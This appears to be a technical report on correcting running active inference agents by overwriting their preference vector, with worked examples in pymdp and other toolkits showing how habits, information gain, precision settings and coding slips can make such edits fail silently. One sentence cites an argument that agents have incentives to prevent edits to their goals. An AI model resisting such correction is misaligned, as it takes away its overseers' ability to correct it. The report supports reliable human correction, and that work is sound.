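# Editing the Preferences of a Running Active Inference Agent: Explicit and Amortized Implementations

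## The claim that an agent can be corrected by editing its preferences

Active inference is a framework for explaining how living things perceive and act, and for building machines that do the same. It came out of theoretical neuroscience, mainly through Karl Friston's work. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings. It uses Bayesian inference to estimate their current state, and it chooses actions by comparing their likely outcomes with the outcomes it prefers.

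An active inference agent's preferences are numbers stored in a labelled part of its model. An operator who dislikes what the agent is doing can, at least in principle, overwrite those numbers and let it keep running. A conventional neural network usually can't be edited this way, because whatever goals it has are spread across its weights. Some leading active inference researchers treat this difference as a reason to favour the framework for AI systems that people need to audit and govern. Whether the agent then behaves as the new numbers imply depends a good deal on its implementation.

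### What the agent stores

Most of these agents treat the world as a partially observable Markov decision process. Time moves in steps, and the world is always in some hidden state that the agent has to infer from its observations. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) presents a Python library of that name for building such agents and uses the standard letters for the parts of the model.

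The parts are easiest to see in a toy maze that Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, adapted from computational psychiatry. One arm holds cheese and the other a shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either. The agent can enter the left or right arm, or visit a cue where an arrow points to the cheese. Once it enters an arm, it stays there and keeps getting whatever that arm holds.

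- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. An agent that has walked into an arm blind is equally likely to see cheese or shock.
- B, the transitions, gives the probability of each next state under each action. Visiting the cue leads to one of two states, "cheese left" or "cheese right".
- C, the preference vector, scores each observation: cheese high, shock low, the arrows in between. The scores are relative log probabilities, so only the differences between them count.
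- D holds the agent's beliefs about the starting state.
- E, the habit prior, gives each course of action a probability that does not depend on where it would lead. In *Simulating Emotions*, which models how an agent infers emotional states, frequently repeated behaviours get higher values.

A and B together make up the world model. A policy, in agents like this one, is a candidate sequence of actions. (In agents built from trained networks the word means a mapping from states to action probabilities.)

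To choose between policies the agent computes the expected free energy of each, written G. Lower is better. In the form that pymdp works with,

$$G(\pi) = -\sum_\tau \Big( \mathbb{E}_{Q(o_\tau|\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o_\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(o_\tau|\pi)}\, D_{KL}\big[Q(s_\tau|o_\tau,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s_\tau|\pi)\big] \Big)$$

where $Q(o_\tau|\pi)$ is what the agent predicts it will observe at step τ if it follows policy π, and $\tilde P$ is the preference distribution that C encodes. The first term measures how well the predicted observations match the preferences. The second is expected information gain, meaning how far the observations would shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. The agent then turns the scores into probabilities:

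$$q(\pi) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(-\gamma\, G(\pi) + \ln E(\pi)\big)$$

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the results sum to one. The factor γ is the policy precision, which controls how much expected free energy influences the choice, according to *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*. In pymdp, γ is 16 by default. Some versions of the rule add another term. In *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways*, action also depends on variational free energy, F, which accounts for the present situation but not the future.

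Suppose cheese scores +1, shock −1 and either arrow 0, with no habits and a planning horizon of one step. Entering an arm blind and checking the cue both have an expected preference of zero. In the model that Wilson and colleagues use, entering an arm blind yields no information, so its G is 0. Checking the cue yields one bit (0.69 nats), so its G is −0.69. With γ at 16, the agent favours the cue over either arm by about 65,000 to one. If the arrow then points right, going right has a G of −1 and going left a G of +1, so the agent goes right and finds the cheese.

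If we swap the entries for cheese and shock, the agent still visits the cue first, because the swap doesn't affect that calculation. It also reads the arrow as before, since preferences affect only policy selection, as Heins and colleagues explain. It then walks left into the shock. The edit changes two numbers, which takes one line of code in a toolkit, and the agent's behaviour changes to match the new preferences exactly.

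### The case its advocates make

Wilson and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. Their model represents beliefs as probabilities over hidden states and, separately, desires as prior preferences over observations. The agent always acts to minimize expected free energy, so they attribute any odd behavior to "mis-specified beliefs, unusual preferences, or incorrect model assumptions", never to the way it decides. An observer can find the link that failed by following the "agentic action chain" from belief updating, through the preference-weighted score, to the policy and the action. They argue that as agents become more capable of steering their surroundings, governance has to shift from external constraints to "the internal modulation of prior preferences".

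The idea is older than that paper. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) contrast black-box systems with models whose factors are "explicitly labeled", so that a reader can read each factor's contribution directly from the structure. They expect such models to allow "the identification and correction of biases". *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper on the future of AI by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), describes the models as "explicitly queryable" and open to forensic examination, which would let people address biases directly. Friston and Albarracin are authors on all three papers, so the papers are closer to three versions of one research group's view than to three independent endorsements.

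Most of the case for this claim concerns reading an agent's model rather than rewriting it, and none of the three papers reports an agent whose preferences somebody changed while it was running. Wilson and colleagues compute empowerment in a maze, which is roughly the number of distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about, and get 1 bit at the start, 0 bits inside a trap and about 1.58 bits after the cue. But they chose a version of the measure that leaves out preferences, so the values would be the same for an agent that liked shocks. Their conclusion about governing agents through preferences may well be right, but it rests on their argument, and the calculation provides no evidence for it.

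The diagnostic half of the claim does have real content. Suppose the agent sees an arrow pointing right and walks left into the shock. Perhaps it likes shocks. Or perhaps its A matrix has the arrows the wrong way round. An operator who could see only the behaviour might swap the two entries in C and get an agent that finds the cheese every time, because it now seeks shocks and misreads arrows and the two errors cancel. Put that agent in a maze where the cheese is in plain view and it will head for the shock. Somebody who can print A and C sees straight away which one is wrong. (By the same token, if the fault was in A, the right repair was never an edit to the preferences at all.)

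### What the claim takes for granted

Editing C reliably corrects an agent only if C holds all of its preferences, the agent consults C afresh for every decision, nothing else steers its actions, and its world model is good enough to serve the new goal. The maze agent comes close to meeting these conditions. C holds all of its preferences, the agent is small enough to recompute every score for each decision, and its builders gave it true beliefs about the maze. The information term also steers its actions, but this did no harm when the preferences for cheese and shock were swapped, because reading the arrow is useful whichever of the two the agent prefers.

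An agent's preferences may not all sit in C. Albarracin and colleagues also describe E as a "prior preference", in this case for courses of action, so an operator told to edit "the preferences" could edit either one. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats the world model itself as the source of the agent's preferences. In its version of expected free energy, the preferred future is a probability distribution over states of the outside world, and this distribution depends on the data the agent has collected, so the agent can learn its preferences over time. This is attractive if the aim is an agent that learns what people want, but after an operator overwrites such preferences, further experience might change them again.

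Reading C afresh at every decision takes a lot of computation. An agent with three actions that plans ten steps ahead has 59,049 policies to score each time, and the number triples with each further step. Designers of larger agents often use amortized inference instead, which means training a network to output an answer that the agent would otherwise compute anew. A deep active inference agent can have a habit network, which proposes actions from the current state without planning, or a value network, which estimates the long-run score of a state or action without simulating the future. If those networks learned under the old C, overwriting C does not change them until they are retrained. Wilson and colleagues' assurance that the decision mechanism always optimizes expected free energy applies to an agent that computes the score. A network that learned to imitate the result only approximates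 it, and does so for the preferences in force during training.

Habits and curiosity also steer the agent. The habit term in the policy rule, ln E, doesn't contain C, so editing C leaves the habit prior unchanged, and the agentic action chain has no link for habits. If every entry in C is made equal, the maze agent still goes to the cue, because the bit of information is worth 0.69 whatever the agent prefers. So when an operator stops rewarding a place, the agent may still go there to look.

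The requirement on the world model is easy to overlook in a demonstration where the modellers write A and B by hand. An agent that learns A and B from its own experience will learn most about the states its old preferences led it to. A new goal may depend on states it rarely visited, in which case the agent must plan with a poor model even if C is specified perfectly.

All of this assumes that the new values are already in place. Whether an agent would act to prevent the edit is a separate question. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) argues that almost any goal gives an agent an incentive to do so.

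### Two tests for an edit

None of the advocates' papers defines a successful correction of a running agent, so this report uses two tests of its own. An edited agent passes the replanning test if it acts like a planner with the same world model, the new preferences and no other stored goals or habits. It passes the retraining test if it acts like an agent that had the new preferences throughout its learning.

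It is easy to build an agent that fails the replanning test. One example is a maze agent whose moves are chosen by a habit network trained on thousands of runs in which the agent preferred cheese. After the entries for cheese and shock in C are swapped, the network still sends the agent right when the arrow points right, whereas a planner using the new C would go left.

An agent can pass the replanning test but fail the retraining test if its old preferences limited what it learned. Suppose a delivery robot has spent a year preferring that parcels reach the ground-floor desk, and has learned its transition model, B, from wherever it happened to go. The operator then edits C so that the robot prefers delivery to the fourth floor. The robot has no habits and plans every move afresh, so it passes the replanning test. A fresh planner with the same B would also take the long route up the ramps.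 But a robot that had preferred the fourth floor from the start would probably have found the service lift in its first week, so the edited robot still falls short on the retraining test.

How long that lasts depends on what the robot believes about the lift. If it is unsure where the lift goes, curiosity may lead it to find out, provided its designers gave it the right kind. The information term above covers hidden states. Seeking information about B requires another term, which pymdp includes but turns off by default. Heins and colleagues recommend turning it on for agents that learn their transitions. If the robot instead tried the lift twice while the lift was out of order, and became nearly certain that the doors lead nowhere, it expects another try to yield almost no information and no delivered parcels. It therefore keeps to the ramps and still passes the replanning test.

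An edited robot can also pass the retraining test but fail the replanning test. Suppose the robot does know about the lift, but has a habit of returning to its charger at noon, which it would have picked up whichever floor it was serving. On a day when its battery is nearly full, a planner without habits would carry on delivering, but the edited robot goes back to charge, just as its retrained counterpart would.

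## Editing the preference vector in discrete-state toolkits

An agent that rescores every policy at each step should pass the replanning test easily, and several free toolkits support such agents. One of them, pymdp, is a useful example. Its developers have rewritten it in a different programming style, and the same one-line edit works differently in the old and new versions.

### Making the edit in pymdp

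The original pymdp runs on NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays. Its agent is an ordinary Python object, and an operator changes its preferences by assigning to it:

```python
agent.C = new_C
```

C holds one vector for each modality, or channel of observation. The agent keeps its current beliefs and anything it has learned about the world, and it uses the new numbers the next time it compares policies. (It may also have goals in two other fields, H and I, which this line leaves alone.)

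In *Tutorial 2*, Heins instead overwrites one entry of the original array and builds a new agent from it, which starts again from the initial beliefs in D. This suits a demonstration, but doing it halfway through a task would erase what the agent had inferred so far, along with any learned A and B that the operator forgot to pass on.

Since version 1.0.0, pymdp has run on JAX, a numerical library that compiles Python functions to make them faster. According to pymdp's *NumPy/legacy to JAX Migration*, users should now avoid assignments like the one above, because the agent has become a module from Equinox, a JAX library whose objects don't change once they exist. The guide replaces A and B with an Equinox function called `tree_at`. The same pattern works for C:

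```python
agent = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C,), agent, (new_C,))
```

`tree_at` returns a copy of the agent with the new preferences and leaves the original unchanged. After this line, the name `agent` refers to the copy, but any part of the program that already held the original still holds it. Suppose a control loop received the agent as an argument when it started, and the operator runs the edit from somewhere else. The loop keeps using the original agent, with the old preferences, and raises no error. If the operator prints `agent.C` to check, they see the copy's new values, not the ones the loop is using.

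An edit can be lost during learning too. In pymdp, `infer_parameters`, the method that updates A and B from experience, also returns a new agent, which keeps the previous agent's C. If the operator edits a copy at step 100 while the loop continues learning with its own agent, every later agent in the loop has the old preferences. Putting the edited copy into the loop at step 200 would correct the preferences but discard a hundred steps of learning, so the operator has to edit the loop's current agent.

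Beliefs are easier to preserve through an edit in the JAX version than they were before. The program keeps them outside the agent and passes them in at each step, so the edited copy can continue with the same beliefs.

### Changing only part of C by mistake

One `Agent` object in the JAX version can represent several agents running in parallel. Most of its arrays therefore have a leading batch axis, with one entry per agent, even when there is only one agent. An edit translated from the older version needs to account for this axis.

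In his tutorial, Heins sets `C[1][1]`, the preference for the second outcome of the second modality, to zero (Python counts from zero). The literal translation into JAX's update syntax is `C[1].at[1].set(0.0)`, but the second index now selects the second agent. If there is only one agent, JAX drops the out-of-range update without raising an error and returns the old preferences. If there are several, the line sets all of the second agent's preferences in that modality to zero and leaves the other agents unchanged. The correct translation is `C[1].at[..., 1].set(0.0)`, which sets the preference for that outcome to zero for every agent.

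The three dots also cover a possible time axis. For each modality, pymdp accepts either one score per outcome or a table with a row for each step of the plan. With a table, an agent can prefer to see the charger at the third step and be indifferent before then. If the operator edits only the first row, the agent plans for the new outcome at the next step and for the old one at every later step. Rows count from the moment of planning, so the first row always applies to the next step, and the operator can't use the table to schedule a change of preferences for later in the run.

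`tree_at` does not catch any of these mistakes because it replaces the array without running the agent's constructor, and so skips the constructor's checks. The migration guide lists a missing batch axis among the common pitfalls.

### Compiled code and edits midway through a run

JAX compiles a function for arrays of a particular shape and type, then reuses the result. New numbers in a C of the same shape and type should not trigger recompilation, which, according to the migration guide, is reserved for changes to static fields, such as the model's dimensions or the number of policies. Replacing a plain C with one that has a row per planning step triggers one more compilation because it changes the array's shape. So does entering integers, such as `[0, 2]`, where the old array held decimals. The extra compilation takes a little time but has no other effect.

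A compiled function is riskier if it reads the agent from the surrounding program instead of taking it as an argument. JAX then treats C as a constant and builds it into the compiled code, so later edits to C have no effect on that code. pymdp's *Quickstart (JAX)* avoids this by compiling the library's `rollout` function, which runs an agent in an environment, with only the environment and the number of steps fixed. The agent is an ordinary argument, so the next call can use an edited one.

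Nobody can edit the agent from outside during a `rollout` call. As pymdp's *Using rollout() for compiled active inference loops* explains, `rollout` runs for a fixed number of steps inside `jax.lax.scan`, a loop that JAX compiles as a single unit. Control returns to Python only after the last step. An operator who starts a 10,000-step rollout and spots a bad preference at step 50 must either wait for the run to finish or kill it.

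One way around this is to run short rollouts and edit the preferences between them. The `initial_carry` option lets each rollout continue from the last one's carry, which is the state that a compiled loop passes from step to step. pymdp's *Release Notes* mention "updated-agent carries", so the carry can include the agent itself. If an operator passes in an edited agent with the old carry, the rollout may still use the old preferences, so it would be prudent to replace C in both the agent and the carry.

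The other way is an ordinary Python loop that calls `infer_states`, `infer_policies` and `sample_action` in turn. The rollout guide recommends this for environments that JAX can't compile, or for programs that need to do something unusual at each step, which seems to include accepting edits from a human. The new C takes effect at the next call to `infer_policies`. If an edit arrives just after that call, the agent takes only one more action based on the old C, even if it plans ten steps ahead, because it carries out the first action of its plan and then scores all the policies again.

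### From the new numbers to the next action

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left gives outcome 1 with probability 0.9 and outcome 2 with probability 0.1, and going right reverses these probabilities. The agent knows its state and where each action leads, so it has nothing to find out. It has no habits, and C is (2, 0).

When the program calls `infer_policies`, the agent uses B to predict the state that each action leads to and A to predict the outcomes there. It then weights the scores in C by those probabilities:

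$$U(\text{left}) = 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8$$

$$U(\text{right}) = 0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.2$$

With no information to gain, the expected free energy G is just the negative of these numbers, −1.8 for left and −0.2 for right. Left leads by 1.6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit in which C and G are both expressed). With the policy precision γ set to 1, the softmax gives

$$q(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8} + e^{0.2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.6}} \approx 0.83$$

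If the operator changes C to (0, 2), the predicted outcomes stay the same but the two utilities swap. The utility of going right is then 1.6 higher than that of going left, and the probability of going left falls to 0.17.

A new agent with C = (0, 2) and γ = 1 would have the same remaining 17%, so it isn't a trace of the old preferences, and the edited agent passes the replanning test. The 17% is also an effect of the low precision. At pymdp's default γ of 16, the odds in favour of right are $e^{25.6}$, or about 130 billion to one. By default, pymdp also takes the most probable action instead of sampling, so the edited agent would go right every time even with γ at 1.

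`infer_policies` returns the negative of G, so the edited agent's scores are 0.2 for left and 1.8 for right, and the higher one wins. In the old version, pymdp's *Agent class* calls this negated quantity G. The new version calls it `neg_efe`, which is clearer. An operator who checked the edit by reading the old version's scores as G, knowing that lower expected free energy is better, would conclude that a correct edit had the opposite of its intended effect.

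### Shifts, scales and units

In this example, left's lead is always 0.8 times the gap between the two entries of C. Writing the preferences in a few different ways shows the consequences.

| C | Utility of left | Utility of right | Left's lead (nats) | Probability of left at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| (0, 2) | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| (7, 5) | 6.8 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
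| (4, 0) | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| (0.88, 0.12) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Adding 5 to both entries adds 5 to both utilities, so the choice doesn't change. The same is true for longer policies if they all have the same length, because the constant is added to each policy's utility once per step. `construct_policies`, the pymdp function that lists the candidate policies, makes them all equally long.

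The constant can still matter to a planner that compares a score with a fixed number. The tree-search planner in version 1.0.0 has a setting called `neg_efe_stop_threshold`. Suppose it stops searching once a plan scores above 1. With C = (2, 0), going left scores 1.8 and the search ends. With C = (0, −2), the preferences are the same, but going left scores −0.2 and the search continues. An operator who penalizes the bad outcome instead of rewarding the good one might therefore change how long the agent plans, and possibly what it does. A constant could not have this effect in the old version because, according to pymdp's *Control*, the code applies a softmax to C before computing the utilities, which removes any constant. The documentation of the new utility function doesn't mention this step.

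In this example, doubling C changes behaviour in the same way as doubling γ, since both double left's lead in the softmax. Their effects differ when the agent has something to learn. Raising C then gives preferences more weight relative to information, which can change the agent's ranking, whereas raising γ only makes the agent more decisive about the ranking it already has.

The last row of the table shows the effect of an easy mistake. Softmax turns the scores (2, 0) into the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. If the operator thinks of preferences as probabilities and enters those numbers into C, the agent treats them as log probabilities. The gap between the outcomes shrinks from 2 to 0.76, and left's lead shrinks from 1.6 to 0.61. The agent still correctly favours left, so a quick check of its behaviour may well miss the error.

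pymdp's own teaching material uses both formats. Heins, in *Tutorial 1*, builds an agent from scratch on a three-by-three grid and writes C as probabilities, with 1 for the square that the agent should reach and 0 for the other eight. His code takes the logarithm itself, adding a tiny number to avoid the logarithm of zero. Moving away from the goal then costs 36.84 nats and moving to it costs nothing, so the preference is overwhelming. If a reader pasted the same vector into the `Agent` class, which expects logarithms, the goal square would lead the others by just 1 nat. After the softmax the agent's preferred distribution would give the goal 25%, where the tutorial's agent gives it all of the probability.

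### When information outweighs the edit

A preference that is too weak does the most damage when information gain also affects the agent's choice. Suppose reading a signpost on the right would settle an unrelated question for the agent, a gain of one bit, or 0.69 nats. With C = (2, 0), left has a utility advantage of 1.6 and still wins by 1.6 − 0.69 = 0.91. With the mistyped (0.88, 0.12), left's utility advantage is only 0.61, so the confusion of units sends the agent right even though the preferences still favor left.

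A small edit in the correct units can fail to show up for the same reason. An agent with C = (0, 0) goes right to read the signpost. To make it go left, the operator changes C to (0.8, 0). Left now gains 0.64 in utility, which is less than the 0.69 required, so the agent still goes right until it has read the sign. The edit did reach the calculation, since at γ = 1 the probability of left has risen from 0.33 to 0.49, but pymdp takes the most probable action by default, so the agent's behavior doesn't reveal the change. This agent passes the replanning test as well, because any planner with these preferences would go and read the sign. The operator needs to use a larger score, and 0.9 would be enough.

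In Heins's second tutorial, an agent faces two slot-machine arms and doesn't know which one pays more often. It can play an arm or ask for a hint. It believes that the better arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that the hint is right 70% of the time. A loss scores −4, a reward 2, and no result 0.

Playing an arm without a hint has an expected utility of −1 and gives 0.19 nats of information about which arm is better. Asking for the hint has an expected utility of 0 and gives 0.08 nats. The hint therefore scores 0.89 higher in total, and in the log that Heins prints, the agent asks for it first. By the same calculation, the agent should ask again before it plays, and it does. Heins then raises the score of a loss from −4 to 0. This raises the expected utility of playing without a hint to 1, and the new agent plays the left arm immediately.

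Between the two runs, Heins changes the actual reliability of the hint and the arms as well as C. But both runs start with the same blank observation, and the agent picks its first action before it gets any result from the hint or the arms, so only the preferences can explain why the first action changed.

A smaller edit would not have changed that action. By the same calculation, a blind play overtakes the hint only when the score of a loss rises above about −2.2, so after a move from −4 to −3 the agent would still have opened by asking for a hint. An observer would have seen a difference only at the second step, where the agent would have played the arm that the hint favoured instead of asking again. The agent asks for the hint first mainly because a blind play is a bad bet under the old scores, even though playing an arm is more informative. To change the agent's choice, an edit has to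 outweigh the whole gap between the agent's favourite action and the one that the operator wants, whatever that gap consists of.

The JAX version makes the gap easy to measure in advance, since an edited copy doesn't disturb the running agent:

```python
trial = eqx.tree_at(lambda x: (x.C,), agent, (new_C,))
q_pi, scores = trial.infer_policies(qs)
```

The operator can check the probabilities and scores that the new preferences would produce from the agent's current beliefs, and adjust the preferences before using the copy. This check covers only the next decision. Later decisions depend on beliefs the agent doesn't have yet, so an operator with more time might also test the copy on a range of plausible beliefs.

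It would be simpler to turn the information term off with pymdp's `use_states_info_gain` switch, but the agent would then stop looking for information it may need. The maze agent, planning one step ahead, would lose its only reason to check the cue. Edits to C have no effect if another switch, `use_utility`, is off, so that setting is worth checking first.

### SPM, ActiveInference.jl and RxInfer

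Other toolkits store much the same information, but they differ in what an operator has to do to change it.

| Toolkit | Where the preferences are | How a user changes them |
|---|---|---|
| pymdp, NumPy version | `agent.C`, one vector per modality | Assign to the running agent |
| pymdp 1.0.0 | `agent.C`, with a batch axis and an optional axis for planning steps | Create an edited copy and hand it to the loop |
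| ActiveInference.jl | `C`, an argument to the function that creates the agent | Probably assign to the running agent; otherwise create a new one |
| SPM | `C{g}`, a table of outcomes by time for each modality g | Change the model and run the simulation again |
| RxInfer | Wherever the modeller writes them, typically as prior distributions | Depends on the model |

SPM is a MATLAB package for analysing brain images that also contains the original active inference routines. pymdp's developers translated most of their low-level mathematics from it, and the pymdp repository includes MATLAB scripts for checking the translation. One of them gives C a row for each outcome and a column for each of the ten time steps in the run, although its policies look only one step ahead. The columns seem to count from the start of the run, then, whereas the rows in pymdp 1.0.0 count from the moment of planning.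 (The script fills C with random numbers and tests only how the agent infers states, so it is evidence about the format and no more.)

With that layout, a modeller could write a change of preferences into the run beforehand by putting the old scores in columns 1 to 5 and the new ones in columns 6 to 10. This would be a poor model of an operator's correction, because an agent that planned several steps ahead would read the later columns and could start preparing for the new goal before it took effect, whereas an agent whose operator edits C at step 6 gets no warning.

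ActiveInference.jl is a Julia package for researchers who simulate agents or fit them to people's behaviour. According to ComputationalPsychiatry's *Creating the Agent*, the user passes C to `init_aif`, which returns the agent. The package's ActiveInference reference page lists `infer_policies!`, which updates the agent's beliefs about policies. By Julia convention, the exclamation mark means that a function modifies its arguments, so the agent looks like a mutable object, like the one in the old pymdp, and assigning a new C to it should work.

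ActiveInference.jl's defaults are close to pymdp's, with γ at 16 and the same switch for ignoring C, but it samples actions by default. A second precision, α, sharpens the action probabilities before sampling and is also 16 by default, so the difference doesn't show in most runs. If a user sets both precisions to 1, the bottom of the range the documentation calls usual, the left/right agent with its edited C = (0, 2) will still go left about one time in six. The same edit in pymdp, with its default action selection, would send the agent right every time, so someone comparing the two might think the Julia edit had only partly worked.

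RxInfer, also written in Julia, is a general package for Bayesian inference and has no standard agent with a C to overwrite. People do build active inference agents with it. For example, biaslab's *LAIF* contains the simulations for the two-part paper series *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents*. The modeller writes the whole probabilistic model, including the goal, so how an operator edits the goal depends on how the modeller wrote it. If the program passes the goal as an input each time it runs inference, the operator can pass a different one. If the goal is a constant in the model, the operator has to change the model's code and rebuild it.

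## Habit priors that outweigh an edited preference

The left/right agent had no habits. In an agent that has them, the habit term ln E can outweigh the edited preference, so the agent behaves as before even though the operator entered the right numbers and the program used them.

### The override condition

Suppose the edited preferences favour a new policy over the old one. Dividing one policy's probability by the other's cancels the total in the softmax and leaves

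$$\ln\frac{q(\text{old})}{q(\text{new})} = \ln\frac{E(\text{old})}{E(\text{new})} - \gamma\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = G(\text{old}) - G(\text{new})$$

Δ is the new policy's advantage under the edited preferences, in nats. The old policy stays more probable than the new one whenever

$$\ln\frac{E(\text{old})}{E(\text{new})} > \gamma\,\Delta$$

After the edit to C = (0, 2), going right has an advantage of 1.6. A habit prior of E = (0.9, 0.1) makes left nine times as probable as right before the agent considers any outcomes. With γ at 1, this habit contributes ln 9 = 2.20 in favor of left, which outweighs the 1.6 advantage from the new preference. The probability of left falls from 0.98 before the edit to only 0.65 after it, whereas a planner without habits would give it 0.17. The agent therefore fails the replanning test. If it always takes the most probable action, it still goes left every time,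 and the edit appears to have had no effect.

Watching the agent before the edit would not have revealed this habit, because C and E both favoured left. The same problem arises with people. As *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes, a goal, a habit or a mixture of the two can produce the same action, so behaviour alone is a poor guide to what caused it. With a discrete agent, the operator can at least check for a habit directly by printing E.

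The operator could also outweigh the habit by using larger values in C. C = (0, 3) is just enough, giving right a probability of 0.55. Matching the habit-free planner's 0.83 takes a gap of about 4.75 between the two entries, instead of 2. But the larger gap compensates for the habit only in this choice. Wherever no habit opposes the new preference, the agent will pursue outcome 2 more than twice as strongly as the operator intended, and will pass up more information to get it.

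When policies span several steps, whether an edit outweighs a habit also depends on how the agent selects its action. pymdp can pick a whole policy, or it can add up the probabilities of all the policies that start with the same action and pick an action from those totals. Suppose an agent plans three steps ahead, with four policies that start with left and four that start with right. At γ = 1, an edit gives one right-hand policy an advantage of 1 nat over the other seven, while a habit makes each left-hand policy twice as probable as each right-hand one. The favored right-hand policy is still more probable than any single left-hand policy, since 1 is more than ln 2. But if the agent uses the totals, it turns left, because the left-hand policies have a combined weight of 8 against 5.7 for the right-hand ones.

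### What a high precision hides

The policy precision γ multiplies the preferences but not the habit. At pymdp's default of 16, the preferences edited to (0, 2) contribute 25.6 nats against going left, so a habit would need odds of about 130 billion to one in favor of left to outweigh them. With the nine-to-one habit, the agent chooses left with a probability of about 7 in 100 billion. Someone who demonstrated the edit with the default settings would see it work, and might not suspect that the same agent with γ at 1 would still favor left.

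Weak edits still fail at γ = 16. Against a nine-to-one habit, the new action needs an advantage of at least 0.14 nats.

| Edited C | Chance that an action gives its usual outcome | Right's advantage (nats) | Advantage × 16 | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 90% | 1.6 | 25.6 | almost 0 |
| (0, 0.2) | 90% | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.41 |
| (0, 0.15) | 90% | 0.12 | 1.92 | 0.57 |
| (0, 2) | 53% | 0.12 | 1.92 | 0.57 |

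In the last row the operator has reversed the preferences completely, but the agent still favors its habitual action. The two actions lead to nearly the same mixture of outcomes, so even a strong preference between the outcomes gives the agent little reason to switch.

Information gain can also shrink the advantage. In the signpost example, raising the score for left's usual outcome to 0.9 was just enough to draw the agent away from the sign, but left's advantage was only 0.03 nats, or 0.43 after multiplying by 16. A mild habit of going right, with odds of two to one, adds 0.69 in right's favor and would cancel the edit.

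Some agents infer γ instead of using a fixed value. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) simulates habits with such an agent, whose γ falls when the expected free energy of its policies is high. An edit that made every familiar outcome a disliked one could therefore lower γ and give the habit more weight when the operator wanted it to have less. The second precision, α, does not counter a habit, because it applies only after the program has combined C with E and so favours whichever action is already most probable.

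### How an agent learns its habits

In these models, an agent forms a habit by counting how often it follows each policy and turning the counts into E. If the counts start at (1, 1), four trips to the left make them (5, 1). The expected probabilities are then 5/6 and 1/6, which gives odds of 5 and log odds of ln 5 ≈ 1.609. This is just above 1.6, so the habit outweighs the edit at γ = 1.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the counting rule. *Balancing control* (Schwöbel, Markovic and colleagues, 2019) uses the expected logarithm of each probability, whereas the calculation above used the logarithm of the expected probability. With the expected logarithm, counts of (5, 1) give a difference of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 nats, and three repetitions would have been enough. But the paper's update also shares each count among all the policies in proportion to their probabilities, instead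 of giving a full count to the policy the agent followed. If we changed only this part of the first calculation, the left/right agent would need eight trials.

The starting counts matter far more. An agent that starts from (100, 100) needs 400 repetitions to reach the same odds of 5 to 1. Schwöbel and colleagues define a personality trait, habitual tendency, as one divided by the starting count.

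A counted habit grows only logarithmically with experience. Starting from counts of (1, 1), a hundred repetitions give it 4.6 nats and a million give it 13.8. To outweigh the edit to (0, 2) at γ = 16, the agent would have to go left about 130 billion times, which would take more than 400 years at ten decisions a second. Counted habits are therefore mainly a danger when the agent's precision is low or the actions differ little.

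Once a habit has outweighed an edit, whether the agent recovers depends on how it selects actions. If it always takes the most probable action, each further move left strengthens the habit and the edit never takes effect. If it samples its actions, it will sometimes go right, and the count for right will slowly catch up. In a rough calculation that ignores chance, an agent that had gone left 100 times before the edit to (0, 2) would need about 160 more trials at γ = 1 before the two actions became equally likely.

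The counts behind the habit prior record the agent's actions, not the rewards that followed, so overwriting C doesn't change them. Psychologists often used to model habits as stored estimates of reward, but according to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, more recent accounts tie them to repetition. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) similarly describes habitual action as a prior that doesn't depend on the goal, and goal-directed action as the posterior that results once the goal is taken into account.

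pymdp doesn't learn habits of this kind by itself, because `infer_parameters` leaves E alone. A pymdp agent therefore has only the habits that its builder wrote into E, unless the builder has added some counting code. The MATLAB simulations by Friston and colleagues do learn E, as does the model by Schwöbel and colleagues.

### Devaluation in simulated agents

Psychologists have a standard test for habits, called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to press a lever for food, then make the food undesirable, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. If the animal keeps pressing the lever in a test without food, they conclude that it was acting from habit. In a simulated agent, the experimenter can devalue the outcome directly by changing the agent's preferences, which is the same edit an operator would make.

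Friston and colleagues did this in a T-shaped maze with a reward in the left or right arm and a cue in the lower arm. A reward scored 3 and its absence −3. The agent had two moves per trial and could choose one of ten planned sequences of moves or a habit, an eleventh policy that it learned by observing its own planned behaviour. The habit specified a usual next state for each state, regardless of the time or context. The reward stayed in the same arm for all 64 trials.

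Friston and colleagues switched the agent's preferences at trial 48 so that it preferred a neutral outcome to the reward. The agent kept following its habit, which grew stronger with each repetition. When they made the same switch at trial 16, the agent changed its behaviour immediately, before it had sampled the devalued reward, and later formed a new habit that suited its new preferences. The edit therefore passes the replanning test at trial 16 but fails it at trial 48. The researchers show one simulation for each timing and don't try larger edits at trial 48, so it isn't clear how strong a preference the habit could have outweighed.

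E gave this habit only part of its lead. Their policy rule also includes the variational free energy term, F, and the habit scored better on it because it explained the agent's past observations more economically than the planned sequences did. The override condition for this agent therefore has another term on the habit's side:

$$\ln\frac{E(\text{old})}{E(\text{new})} + F(\text{new}) - F(\text{old}) > \gamma\,\Delta$$

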